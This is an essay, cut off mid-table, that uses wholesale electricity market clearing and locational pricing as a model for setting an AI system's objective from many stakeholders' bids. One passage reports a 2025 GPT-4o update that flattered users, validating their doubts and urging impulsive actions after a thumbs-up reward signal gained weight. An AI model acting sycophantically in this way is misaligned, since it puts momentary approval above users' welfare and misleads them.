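# Electricity market clearing as a model for setting AI objectives from many stakeholders' bids

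## The problem of many stakeholders, and why grid markets are proposed as a model

An AI system's objective is what its developers train or instruct it to pursue, including how it should trade one aim against another. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions has to be both informative and careful, and improving one often worsens the other. The system's stakeholders are the people and groups its answers affect, whether or not they use the product or pay for it. They rarely agree on how to balance these aims, yet a single model usually serves all of them.

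Wholesale electricity markets deal with a similar conflict. In much of the United States, an independent grid operator collects bids from sellers who want a high price for power and buyers who want a low one. It solves one optimisation problem to determine which power plants run, how much power each produces, and a set of prices. A similar mechanism might turn the valuations of many stakeholders into an AI system's objective.

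### How developers set objectives now

Large developers start from a written document. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how it works. Its core is a "chain of command" that gives every rule and instruction an authority level. When two of them conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions on contributing to serious harm, override requests from users and from businesses building on the model. Users and businesses can change defaults, such as tone or point of view.

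The chain of command ranks people who give instructions. Someone who gives none, such as a patient's relative or insurer, has only the protection that the written rules provide, so it matters who writes them. At OpenAI, dozens of staff have contributed text, anyone in the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The company does not expect more intelligent models to make this work unnecessary because, it writes of ethics and values, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

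Anthropic also works from a document. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the later stages of that model's training aimed at behaviour in line with the values in a written constitution. Anthropic also engages workers through outside platforms for tasks including "preference selection", which usually means picking the better of two answers.

Picking answers matters because of what developers do with the picks. No workforce could rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict what human raters would prefer, and its scores then stand in for theirs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the loop. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things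 as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest version, which OpenAI may or may not use, the total reward for an answer *y* is a weighted sum:

$$R(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y) + \dots + w_k r_k(y)$$

Each *r* is the score on one signal, and each *w* is the weight the developer gives that signal. The weights set the trade-offs between signals.

OpenAI wrote that account because the weights on its reward signals had gone wrong. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly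 off, but users in a small trial had liked it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release. By OpenAI's account, nobody had decided that a user's momentary approval should count for more than the user's welfare, and this weighting resulted from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

Developers have also occasionally consulted the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt, which gathered people's preferences on an online deliberation platform, turned them into a constitution and trained a language model on it. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of several prompts on subjects where the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the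 Model Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That 80% is less reassuring than it looks because, as OpenAI points out, the reasoning model had trained on data about human preferences, which may account for some of the agreement. Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another as an objective must. OpenAI's internal review then adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred some and set others aside. It considered the public's preferences alongside safety policy and product changes already under way, with no stated rule for how much each should count.

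### A medical assistant with four kinds of stakeholder

Suppose a hospital network offers its patients an assistant built on a language model. Patients use it to understand their illness and their options. Clinicians have to deal with the consequences of the advice it gives between appointments. The insurer pays for whatever treatment follows, and a health regulator is responsible for the safety of the whole population, including people who never use the assistant. *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* (2025), a review of the field, notes that some of these groups approach the technology differently, with patients wanting to know more about managing and preventing disease and payers wanting to evaluate a patient's records before authorising a claim.

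Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes a case of this conflict. A young boy is short for his age and has low growth hormone levels, with no clear cause. A researcher asked GPT-4 to assess him as a paediatric endocrinologist would, and it recommended growth hormone. When asked to take the view of an insurance representative, it produced a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing to pay. The case is weak evidence about GPT-4, which is now very old, because any system that follows instructions will argue a side when told to. But the medical facts were identical both times and did not settle the answer. An assistant in daily use has to favour one side by default, and which side it favours depends on somebody's choices.

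The developer could try to settle the matter by having each group score two possible answers from 1 to 10. The scores below are invented.

| Group | "Press for treatment now" | "Wait and measure again" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and parents | 9 | 4 |
| Clinicians | 6 | 7 |
| Insurer's staff | 2 | 8 |
| Regulator's staff | 4 | 7 |

If the pool of raters consists of 60 patients and parents, 30 clinicians, 5 people from the insurer and 5 from the regulator, pressing for treatment beats waiting by an average of 7.5 to 5.25. If the developer recruits 25 from each group, waiting wins by 6.5 to 5.25, even though no rater has changed their mind. The number of people recruited from each group determined its weight, and a person who sees only the final averages cannot recover those weights. It is also unclear whether the scores should be added together at all, since a parent's 9 and an insurer's 8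 may represent very different stakes.

Experts also disagree about such decisions, so the developer may not be able to avoid the problem by deferring to them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians and 12 language models 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favoured different values. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each model, by contrast, was usually consistent with itself. The models answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. How much a model's answers varied was almost unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed (the average correlation was −0.005).

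Most of the models had priorities within the range that the physicians showed. The problem is that a single model would apply the same priorities to every patient it advises, as Chandak and colleagues point out, whereas a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor. Their panel also included only physicians, and adding insurers and regulators would probably not have produced more agreement.

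*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) suggests labels that would disclose a clinical model's default values, with separate entries for resource allocation and individual patient care. Such labels would usefully show people how the model weights these values, but they would not settle who should choose the weights.

### Valuations and how to add them up

Economists have a standard vocabulary for this problem. A *valuation* is how much an outcome is worth to one party, in some unit that all parties share. The *total benefit* of an outcome is the sum of everyone's valuations of it, minus what it costs to bring about. *Aggregation* is any procedure that goes from many people's valuations or preferences to one collective choice. Averaging ratings is a form of aggregation, and so is majority voting. So is choosing the outcome *x* with the greatest total benefit:

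$$\max_x \; \sum_i v_i(x) - C(x)$$

Here *v* with the subscript *i* is the valuation of party *i*, and *C* is the cost.

Developers who train models on human comparisons also aggregate preferences, whether or not they mean to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research showing that common training methods amount to particular voting rules, most often the Borda count, even where the designers intended to stay neutral. Under a Borda count, an option earns a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks below it. The rule ignores how much is at stake for each voter. A rater who finds one answer marginally better gives the same label as a rater whose health depends on the difference.

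Bids supply that missing quantity, because each party states how much an outcome is worth to it. A party that bids high may have to pay, whereas it can give a score of 10 out of 10 for free. This is the main attraction of a market for someone who wants to set an AI system's objective.

A market also gives some people's welfare more weight than others'. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, drew an early link between market theory and AI objectives. They call aggregating preferences, when an AI system affects several people, "the basic alignment problem" that the central theorems of welfare economics address. According to those theorems, trade under ideal conditions leads to an outcome that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The weights depend on what each person owned at the start, so someone who begins with little gets little weight.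 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest on individuals' own assessments alone, because a society must also make collective judgements about which values to pursue. If they are right, bidding can make the weights explicit, but people must still decide what the weights should be.

### What a grid operator does

Users of a power grid have to make decisions jointly because supply must match demand at every moment and each transmission line can carry only so much power before it overheats. Electricity also spreads over every available path, so a sale between two parties changes how much the lines can carry for everyone else. Bilateral deals alone cannot keep the grid within its limits, so somebody has to look at all the transactions together.

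In regions with organised wholesale markets, the grid operator does this. The operator, called an independent system operator (ISO) or regional transmission organisation (RTO), runs the transmission grid and the market but has no electricity of its own to sell. Generators, the companies that own power plants, submit offers stating what they will accept for a given quantity. Buyers submit bids stating what they will pay. They are mostly utilities and retailers that supply homes and businesses, along with some large industrial consumers. A regulator, which for most American markets is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approves the rules and can order changes to them, but does not choose which plants run at a given time.

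The operator then clears the market. *Storage-Based Strategic Manipulation of Constraint-Binding Patterns in Power Networks* (2026) formulates this as minimising the cost of generation minus the benefit to consumers, within the limits of the plants and the network. This is equivalent to maximising the total-benefit formula above, with physical constraints added. The same calculation gives a price for each location, and in the real-time market the operator typically repeats it every five minutes.

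Market clearing appeals to people who worry about AI objectives for three reasons. The operator doesn't need to know why a hospital values power more than an aluminium smelter does, because each states its own figure. Bidders cannot buy a schedule that overloads a line, however much they offer, much as users cannot instruct a model to break a hard rule. A generator that did not run can find out why by comparing its offer with the price at its location, whereas a patient who dislikes an AI assistant's default has nothing comparable to look up.

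Most households, however, do not state their valuations in the wholesale market. They pay a retail tariff and a utility buys on their behalf, so the market receives no information about what an hour of heating is worth to them. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) models a market in which demand is a fixed quantity and only the suppliers bid, which is close to the truth for these households.

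### Who has connected bidding with AI objectives

Several lines of research come close to this idea. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) puts an auction inside a single AI system. Each objective has its own policy (a learned rule for choosing actions), which proposes an action and a bid in each round. However, the bidders are software, and the designers settle the trade-off between objectives in advance by defining overall success as the simple sum of the rewards on all of them. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) treats market rules as part of aligning AI agents that trade, but takes the agents' objectives as given. In other auctions, bids influence what a language model writes, and the bidders are mostly advertisers.

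In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise both market design and training on human feedback for representing what people care about as preferences or utilities. They argue that a preference lumps a person's values together with impulses and social pressure, and does not record the person's reasons.

The closest proposal comes from the economist Lynne Kiesling, in a 2026 essay on her site Knowledge Problem. Kiesling has worked on transactive energy, a scheme in which thermostats, water heaters and car chargers bid for electricity and a local market sets a price every few minutes. When too many devices draw power at once, the price rises and some of them cut back, which reduces the load. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand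 by 15 to 17%. The load on the local line stayed under a capacity limit that varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts.

Kiesling offers this as a model for governing AI agents. She argues that developers today evaluate a system once and then deploy it, but need a mechanism that keeps correcting errors while the system runs. She thinks such a mechanism is possible "because we've already built one, just not for AI". The trial is good evidence that bidding can keep electricity use within a physical limit. But each household bid for its own electricity, and could use more or less without its neighbours having to do the same, whereas a medical assistant's default behaviour is a single setting for everybody. Kiesling is also concerned with agents that stray from what people want, and does not ask what to do when people want different things.

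No one appears to have published the full proposal, in which stakeholders submit bids and a grid-style calculation returns an AI system's objective together with prices. For now, it combines ideas from separate literatures. The clearing calculation comes from power engineers, and the aggregation problem comes from economists and AI researchers who mostly had other mechanisms in mind.

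## How a grid market turns bids into decisions and prices

A bid or offer in a grid market is a short list of quantities and prices for one place and one hour. A generator might offer 50 megawatts (MW) at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh, one megawatt sustained for an hour) and another 30 MW at $35. *Economics of Grid-Supported Electric Power Markets* (Tesfatsion, 2024) describes the format American operators use. They limit the number of price-quantity steps, to ten in New England and nine in the Midwest. A seller's prices cannot fall from one step to the next, and a buyer's cannot rise. Participants can also submit a quantity with no price, and the operator must then serve that demand, or take that supply, at whatever price results.

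The operator clears the market for each hour of the next day, then again at short intervals on the day itself as forecasts change. Participants settle the scheduled quantities at the day-ahead prices and any later adjustments at the real-time prices. The operator solves much the same problem each time.

### The clearing problem

The operator chooses an output *g* for each generator *i* and a quantity *d* for each buyer *j* so as to solve

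$$\max \; \sum_j B_j(d_j) - \sum_i C_i(g_i)$$

where *B* is the benefit implied by a buyer's bids and *C* is the cost implied by a seller's offers. This is the earlier total-benefit formula with stated benefits and costs in place of true ones, and strategic bidders may state something other than the truth.

The grid's physical limits become constraints, with a balance at every node (a point where power enters or leaves the network) and a limit *F* on the flow *f* along each line:

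$$\text{generation at } n + \text{net flow into } n = \text{demand at } n \quad \text{for every node } n$$

$$|f_\ell| \le F_\ell \quad \text{for every line } \ell$$

Each generator also has a maximum output.

A grid with two nodes can show how bids become decisions and prices. Generators at node A offer 400 MW at $20, and generators at node B offer 300 MW at $50. Customers will pay any price for the 100 MW they need at A and the 200 MW they need at B. Another buyer at B bids $40 for 20 MW. The line between the nodes carries at most 100 MW and loses no power.

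The line is too small for A's generators to supply everyone, so they produce 200 MW, half for local customers and half for export, and generators at B produce the other 100 MW. The operator refuses the $40 bid because another megawatt-hour at B would have to come from a generator whose offer is $50.

| One hour | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| Demand served | 100 MW | 200 MW |
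| Price per MWh | $20 | $50 |
| Buyers pay | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Sellers receive | $4,000 | $5,000 |

Buyers pay $12,000 and sellers receive $9,000. The $3,000 difference, called congestion rent, arises because the operator buys 100 MWh at A for $20 per MWh and sells them at B for $50 per MWh.

The operator turns away a customer at B willing to pay $40, even though customers at A pay $20, because the line is already full and cutting demand at A would not get more power to B. Some of B's fixed demand could be worth less than $40 to the people using it, in which case the operator has refused the wrong customer. It cannot find out, because the 200 MW of fixed demand came without a price.

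### Prices as shadow prices

The calculation that sets the schedule also produces the $20 and $50 prices. They are shadow prices, which measure how much the best achievable total would change if a constraint moved by one unit. Let *x* be the quantity sold to the $40 buyer, λ the multiplier on each node's balance constraint, and μ the multiplier on the line constraint.

$$\mathcal{L} = 40x - 20g_A - 50g_B + \lambda_A(g_A - f - 100) + \lambda_B(g_B + f - 200 - x) + \mu(100 - f)$$

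Generators at A are running below their maximum, so at the optimum a small change in their output must leave the total unchanged. That requires λ to equal 20 at A. By the same reasoning it equals 50 at B. A small change in the flow must also make no difference, which gives

$$\mu = \lambda_B - \lambda_A = 50 - 20 = 30$$

The multipliers on the node balances are the locational marginal prices (LMPs). Each LMP is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at its node. The multiplier on the line is the hourly saving from one more megawatt of line capacity. It is $30 here because the extra capacity would let a generator that bids $20 per megawatt-hour replace one that bids $50.

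A shadow price holds only for small changes. Each of the next 100 MW of line capacity would be worth $30, because it would displace B's generators. Each of the 20 MW after that would be worth only $20, because it would bring $20 power to the $40 buyer. Any capacity beyond that would be worth nothing. Multiplying today's shadow price by the size of a large new line would therefore overstate the line's value.

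Engineers and economists worked out this theory in the 1980s. Bohn, Caramanis and Schweppe (1984), in *Optimal Pricing in Electrical Networks over Space and Time*, derived prices for a network with random failures and uncertain demand. *Spot Pricing of Electricity* (Schweppe, Caramanis and colleagues, 1988) combined the theory with the practical details of a marketplace built on such prices. In *Contract Networks for Electric Power Transmission* (1990, revised 1992), the economist William Hogan argued that the natural price of moving power between two nodes is the difference between the prices at those nodes. He therefore proposed long-term rights that pay their holders the congestion rent. In the example, a buyer at B who held the rights to 100 MW from A would receive the $3,000, and would in effect buy those 100 MWh at A's price.

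Operators usually publish an LMP in three parts:

$$\text{LMP} = \text{energy} + \text{congestion} + \text{losses}$$

The energy part is the same everywhere and equals the price at a reference node. If A is the reference, B's $50 price is $20 for energy plus $30 for congestion. If B is the reference, A's $20 price is $50 for energy minus $30 for congestion. The choice of reference is arbitrary and changes only how each price is divided. Prices also reflect losses, because lines lose some of the power they carry as heat. If the last megawatt-hour sent to B along an uncongested line lost 2% on the way, B's price would be about $20.41. Boeschemeier and Schwenen (2026), in *Designing Second-Best Price Zones in Electricity Markets*, find that congestion accounts for most of the price differences between places in American markets.

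Prices become less intuitive when a network has loops, as real networks do. *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies* (Savitski, 2019) works through a triangle of three nodes joined by identical lines. A generator at node 1 offers power at $10, a generator at node 2 offers it at $20, and node 3 has 400 MW of demand. Two thirds of each generator's power flows directly to node 3, and one third flows through the other generator's node, over the line between nodes 1 and 2. That line carries at most 100 MW, so the cheap generator cannot meet all the demand. In the least-cost schedule, it produces 350 MW and the expensive one produces 50 MW.

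The price at node 3 is $15, although nobody offered that price. Supplying one more megawatt-hour there without adding to the flow on the full line takes half a megawatt-hour from each generator, because their flows on that line run in opposite directions and cancel. The price is therefore the average of their $10 and $20 offers. A customer at node 3 would need a model of the network as well as the list of offers to check it.

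Transmission prices can be negative. In an example from lecture slides by Hogan (2025), power costs 55 at one location and 51 at another, so the price of sending it from the first to the second is minus 4.

When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) first approved LMPs in 1997, for the mid-Atlantic operator PJM, opponents said they were too complex and that nobody could know them in advance. As Savitski recounts, they also objected that cheap plants would receive the same price as the most expensive plant running. Supporters answered that prices that differ by location show investors where to build. Paying each seller only what it asked would also give cheap plants a reason to ask for more.

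### Start-up costs and side payments

In the two-node example, no one has a reason to depart from the operator's schedule. At $50, B's generators are paid exactly their stated cost for each unit, so they are willing to produce 100 MW, and the $40 buyer does not want power. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium. It is a large part of the appeal of market prices, because people who look only at the price make the choices that the optimal schedule requires.

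Such prices are guaranteed to exist only when goods are divisible and, roughly, each further unit costs at least as much to produce as the one before. Power plants often violate these conditions. In *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets*, Ahunbay, Bichler and Knörr (2022) explain that equilibrium prices do not exist in general because plants have start-up costs and minimum output levels.

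Suppose that the 300 MW at B come from a single plant that costs $1,000 to start, on top of its $50 per megawatt-hour. The optimal schedule still requires 100 MW from the plant, but no price would lead the owner to choose that amount. Below $53.33, the owner loses money even at full output and would rather stay shut. Above $53.33, the owner would want to sell all 300 MW. At exactly $53.33, the owner is indifferent between producing nothing and producing 300 MW.

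The operator therefore fixes the schedule first and then looks for tolerable prices. It makes up any loss with a side payment, known as a make-whole payment. Three possible prices at B have different drawbacks:

| Price at B | Loss at 100 MW, covered by a side payment | Owner's gain from running at full output instead |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $53.33 | $667 | $667 |
| $60 | $0 | $2,000 |

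Most American markets use some version of the method that produces $50, which holds each plant's on-or-off decision fixed and computes shadow prices for the rest of the problem. Convex hull pricing would give $53.33, which minimises the most the owner could gain by disobeying, but it is hard to compute exactly on a real grid. A price of $60 removes the side payment but gives the owner a strong reason to produce too much, so the operator would have to penalise deviations.

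Ahunbay and colleagues conclude that designing a pricing rule is a problem with several conflicting objectives. They propose a rule that balances side payments against accurate congestion signals without requiring anyone to choose weights. In their experiments, it needed much smaller side payments than the usual method. But somebody has to decide that those are the right two aims to balance. Electricity pricing still depends on such judgements, which suggests that using a market to set an AI system's objective would not remove them either.

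Minimum output levels cause stranger results. Suppose the plant at B cannot run below 150 MW. The operator still needs it, because the line alone cannot serve B. But when the plant produces 150 MW, the line is no longer full, so the next megawatt-hour can come from A. The price at B falls from $50 to $20, and the operator accepts the $40 bid it refused before. The plant earns $3,000 but costs $8,500 to run, so other participants must fund a side payment of $5,500. An investor who looked only at the $20 price would wrongly conclude that B has plenty of cheap power.

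Ahunbay and colleagues quote FERC's concern that side payments weaken the market's ability to send useful price signals. Tesfatsion writes that the rules for these payments differ among the seven American operators, and that the payments often don't cover everything a supplier spends to be available.

### Numbers that administrators set

Bids determine only part of the outcome, because regulators and operators set many of the quantities in the clearing problem, and participants cannot change these by bidding.

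The reliability standard is how often planners will tolerate shortages, commonly one day in ten years in North America. The reserve requirement is the spare capacity that the operator keeps ready in case a plant or line fails. It is a constraint in the clearing problem, so it has its own shadow price. As Tesfatsion explains, that price reflects the energy revenue that generators give up by holding capacity back. Participants can see from the price what the last unit of reserve costs, but not whether the requirement is too high, because the people the reserve protects have not stated what that protection is worth to them.

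Numbers set by administrators matter most in a shortage. Suppose the plant at B breaks down. The line delivers 100 MW and the fixed demand is 200 MW, so the operator has to disconnect half of the demand. No generator at B is left to set the price, so the operator needs an assumed *value of lost load*, an estimate of what a megawatt-hour is worth to a customer who is cut off. If that value is $5,000 per MWh, the customers at B who keep their power would owe $500,000 for the hour. If the regulator had capped prices at $1,000 per MWh, they would owe $100,000. Both prices are invented, but the price in a real shortage can also depend on an official estimate or a cap that no buyer bid.

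Administrators also decide how finely prices vary by location. Generators in American markets receive the price at their own node, but most buyers pay an average over a zone. According to Boeschemeier and Schwenen, New York averages about 600 nodes into 11 zones, and California averages more than 2,200 into four. The boundaries mostly follow state lines or the territories of old utilities, and many have not moved since the markets adopted nodal pricing up to three decades ago. Boeschemeier and Schwenen measure how much of the local variation in prices the zones capture, and find that redrawing the zones without adding any would improve that measure by 19% in New York, 22% in California and 95% in New England.

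Regulators favoured averaging because they wanted to shield customers from the risk of living where power is expensive and to avoid charging neighbours different prices. They judged this to be fairer, but averaging makes the prices less accurate.

Several Latin American systems with a lot of hydropower schedule plants using audited costs instead of sellers' bids (Munoz, Wogrin and colleagues, 2017, *Economic Inefficiencies of Cost-based Electricity Market Designs*). US operators do the same for sellers with demonstrated local market power. Regulators choose among such designs, and Wolak observes in *Wholesale electricity market design* that political factors can drive the first choice and then make the design harder to improve.

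### Evidence that the markets lower costs

Before these markets existed, American utilities mostly ran their own plants and traded with their neighbours by private agreement. The economist Steve Cicala estimated what changed when regions let a market decide which plants would run. Regions switched at different times, so Cicala could use hourly data on supply and demand to compare those that had switched with those still using the old system. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the work, *Imperfect Electricity Markets versus Imperfect Regulation* (2017), reports that markets cut generation costs by $3 billion a year, as utilities coordinated more and the most expensive plants ran less. The version Cicala published in 2022 put the saving at about 5% of production costs.

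Sellers with market power can raise prices in these markets. Utility Dive reported Cicala's statement that the cost reductions far outweigh the resulting losses. The study compares market scheduling with the older arrangements, so it cannot show how much of the saving comes from nodal prices.

California and Texas provide more direct evidence, because both had zonal prices before they moved to nodal ones. California switched on 1 April 2009, largely without incident according to *Market Redesign and Technology Upgrade*. In *Measuring the Benefits of Greater Spatial Granularity in Short-Term Pricing*, Wolak (2011) compared the hourly output of individual generating units before and after the switch, and estimated their costs from their technical characteristics and daily gas prices. Wolak found that gas-fired plants started up more often under nodal pricing, but their fuel use and operating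 costs each fell by more than 2%.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of Nodal Market Design in the Texas Electricity Market*, Triolo and Wolak (2022) estimated that Texas's switch from zonal to nodal market design cut the daily variable costs of thermal plants, which burn fuel to generate power, by 3.9% for the same output and underlying conditions. Buyers seem to have benefited too, since Zarnikau, Woo and Baldick found that prices fell by about 2%, according to Knowledge Problem's *Did Ercot's Shift from Zonal to Nodal Market Design Reduce Electric Power Prices?*

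Both comparisons are before-and-after studies of one state, so another change at the same time could explain part of the result. But their results agree, and theory predicts the effect. Even a few per cent is a lot of money when fuel bills run to billions of dollars.

The Texas study also found that carbon dioxide emissions and the total amount of fuel burned, measured by heat content, rose after the switch. Costs still fell, which suggests that the new schedule relied more on cheap fuel. The operator minimised the costs that sellers stated, and Texas put no price on carbon, so the calculation left out the harm from emissions. The people who bear that harm did not bid. An operator could add an emissions charge, but somebody would have to choose its size.

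### Whether a price per megawatt-hour measures value

This evidence does not settle whether an LMP measures what electricity is worth. Schweppe and colleagues started from the position that society must treat electric energy as a commodity whose value varies by time and place. Tesfatsion argues that electric energy is not a commodity and that the standard case for LMPs therefore fails.

Tesfatsion defines a commodity as a good whose units are perfect substitutes for every trader at a given place and time. Wheat of a given grade meets this definition, but electricity does not. Tesfatsion illustrates this with four ways to deliver 12 MWh to one node over one day: 24 MW for the first half-hour and then nothing, a steady 0.5 MW all day, 1 MW in every other hour, or any pattern the customer chooses that totals 12 MWh. A hospital would have little use for the half-hour burst and would presumably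 pay most for the freedom to choose.

Buyers cannot say what the next megawatt-hour is worth to them unless they know what pattern it belongs to. Tesfatsion compares them to someone asked how many pieces of fruit they would buy at each price from a sealed bag of apples and oranges. If buyers have no definite answer, they have no well-defined demand curve, and the operator cannot claim that the price equals the benefit of one more unit.

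Tesfatsion thinks that suppliers mainly sell readiness, the guaranteed ability to produce power in a range of patterns if the operator calls for it. In this view, they should offer two-part contracts, as insurers do. The operator would pay in advance for availability, which would cover start-up costs, and later for whatever the plant delivered. Most make-whole payments would then be unnecessary.

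Tesfatsion reports and rejects a common defense of the current system, that it is the best available option because the only alternatives are cruder zonal prices or a return to prices that administrators set from costs. Tesfatsion offers the two-part contracts as a third alternative. Their developers have simulated them on test grids of up to 118 nodes, but nobody has yet shown that they would outperform LMPs on a real grid with thousands of nodes and sellers looking for loopholes.

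A defender could also object that the example spreads the 12 MWh over a whole day, whereas the day-ahead market sets a new price every hour and the real-time market every five minutes. A customer who takes 24 MW for half an hour pays the prices of that half-hour, so the four patterns already cost different amounts. This seems to answer much of the example as stated, but it does not address the value of being able to decide later or the strain on a plant that has to change its output quickly. Operators in California, the Midwest and the southern Plains have won approval for separate products that pay for fast changes in output. Tesfatsion objects that a plant produces energy, capacity and speed together, as features of a single stream of power, and that they cannot sensibly be priced independently.

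The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of the price. LMPs work reasonably well for getting the right plants running, and the savings in California and Texas are evidence of that. But those studies measured what generators spent, and an operator can reduce spending without knowing much about what buyers value. Tesfatsion's criticism holds up on that point, because buyers in the day-ahead market can state a price for each quantity in each hour but can't indicate that they would pay more for a steadier supply.

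## What would be bid for: the analogy stated premise by premise

A buyer in a day-ahead electricity market bids for something fairly well-defined, a number of megawatt-hours at one node in one hour. It is much less clear what a patient or an insurer would bid for in a market that decided how an AI system behaves.

### How the parts correspond

Most parts of a grid market have a plausible counterpart.

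| Grid market | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bids and offers | Stakeholders' valuations of the ways the system might behave | Grid bidders value their own power, while stakeholders value behaviour that also affects others |
| Nodes | Contexts, such as questions about a child's growth | Somebody has to decide where one context ends and another begins |
| Line limits | Safety rules | Many rules are not quantities |
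| LMPs | The price of a constraint in a given context | The bidders may not include the people whom the constraint protects |
| The grid operator | Whoever runs the mechanism | A developer in this role would also be selling the system |
| Instructions to power plants | The objective that the system's developer gives it | Meters record what a plant does, but a model may not behave as its developer intended |

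Suppose a hospital network lets its assistant discuss medicine doses without a nurse's check, but limits each clinic to 100 such conversations a day. The clearing calculation would give each clinic's limit a shadow price, which is the stated benefit that one more unchecked conversation would add. If that price were $30 in the children's clinic and $2 in the skin clinic, the network's managers could see where raising the limit would add the most stated benefit. They could not conclude that the children's limit is too tight, because unless the people at risk have bid, the $30 leaves out the harm that the checks prevent. The Texas calculation left out the harm from carbon emissions in the same way.

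Some rules would have no price. A flat prohibition on helping to make a weapon, for example, can't be relaxed by one unit, so it would remove options before anyone bid.

### Six premises

Since nobody has published the full proposal, its argument has to be reconstructed. It seems to need six premises:

1. Stakeholders can bid for something definite. All bidders understand it in the same way, and somebody can check whether the system delivers it.
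2. Bids report what the outcomes are really worth to the bidders.
3. No bidder, or group of bidders acting together, can bend the result to its own profit.
4. The people affected accept the rules, even when a decision goes against them.
5. Bids weigh people fairly.
6. Everything that matters about the system's behaviour can go into a bid.

If all six premises hold, a clearing calculation can turn stakeholders' bids into an objective the system ought to pursue, and can also put a price on each constraint.

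The premises do not have to hold perfectly. OpenAI's reviewers weigh the public's preferences against other considerations with no stated rule, and a flawed market might still improve on that. But meeting one premise does not make up for failing another. If every bid is honest but rich bidders count for more, the calculation will still maximise the wrong total. Premise 1 has to come first, because nobody can tell whether a bid is honest or fair without knowing what it is for.

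### Computing time, single answers and shared settings

People could bid for at least three different things, and the case for a market varies a great deal between them.

Computing time is the easiest to define. An hour on a given processor is much the same for everyone, and if one user has it, another cannot. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine AI assistants that bid for scarce things on their users' behalf. When two assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, one gives way in return for payment in a currency made for AI agents, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its user. Such a currency might also buy computing time. Premise 1 holds for computing time, but the market would determine only whose requests the system serves, not how it should treat them.

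Stakeholders could also bid over a single answer. The parents of the short boy and their insurer might each bid on whether the assistant mentions growth hormone. Everyone can read the answer, so it is fairly clear what they are bidding for. But both parties get the same text, so the insurer cannot have a cautious version while the parents act on an encouraging one. Auctioning every answer would also require a rule for turning bids into text. That rule would be the same for all patients, so somebody would have to settle it before the first auction.

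A rule of that kind is a *shared setting*, a choice about the system's behaviour that is the same for everyone it affects. Setting an objective mostly means choosing shared settings, so the proposal has to handle them.

They are also the hardest to define. "The assistant mentions every reasonable treatment" could describe a model that lists ten drugs without comment or one that discusses three at length, and an insurer might object strongly to only one of them. Electricity has a milder version of this problem, since a megawatt-hour can be delivered in many patterns. *Transactive Design for Integrated Transmission and Distribution Systems* (Tesfatsion, 2026) describes how market operators address it by requiring bids in standard blocks, such as a fixed quantity for each hour of the day. An AI mechanism could similarly offer a short menu of settings, each with sample answers. Bidders would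 then know what they were choosing between, but whoever wrote the menu would already have made many of the decisions.

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by letting users choose settings for themselves. If patients disagree about tone, each can choose a tone, and nobody needs to bid on it. This works for choices that affect only the person making them, so it does not help the insurer, which pays for the treatment no matter which patient asked about it.

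### Why one price is enough for electricity

Electricity is what economists call a private good. Each buyer at a node can take a different quantity, and one buyer's megawatt-hour is not available to another. A single price therefore suits everyone. Each buyer *i* increases its quantity *q* until the next unit is worth no more than the price *p*, which at the optimum equals the cost of supplying one more unit:

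$$v_i'(q_i) = p = C'(Q) \quad \text{for every buyer } i$$

Here *v′* is the value of the next unit to the buyer, *Q* is the total quantity and *C′* is the cost of the next unit.

A shared setting is a public good, or a public harm for those who dislike it. Everyone gets the same quantity, and one person's use leaves no less for the others. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the condition for the best quantity in 1954. Since each unit benefits everyone at once, its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person, and that sum should equal its cost:

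$$\sum_i v_i'(q) = C'(q)$$

Suppose the hospital network is deciding how many hours a day a nurse should spend reviewing the assistant's answers, at a cost of $100 an hour. The review protects all patients alike. The invented figures below show what the next hour is worth to each group when the nurse already works *q* hours a day.

| Group | Value of the next hour | Price per hour when *q* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
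| Patients | 80 − 6*q* | $50 |
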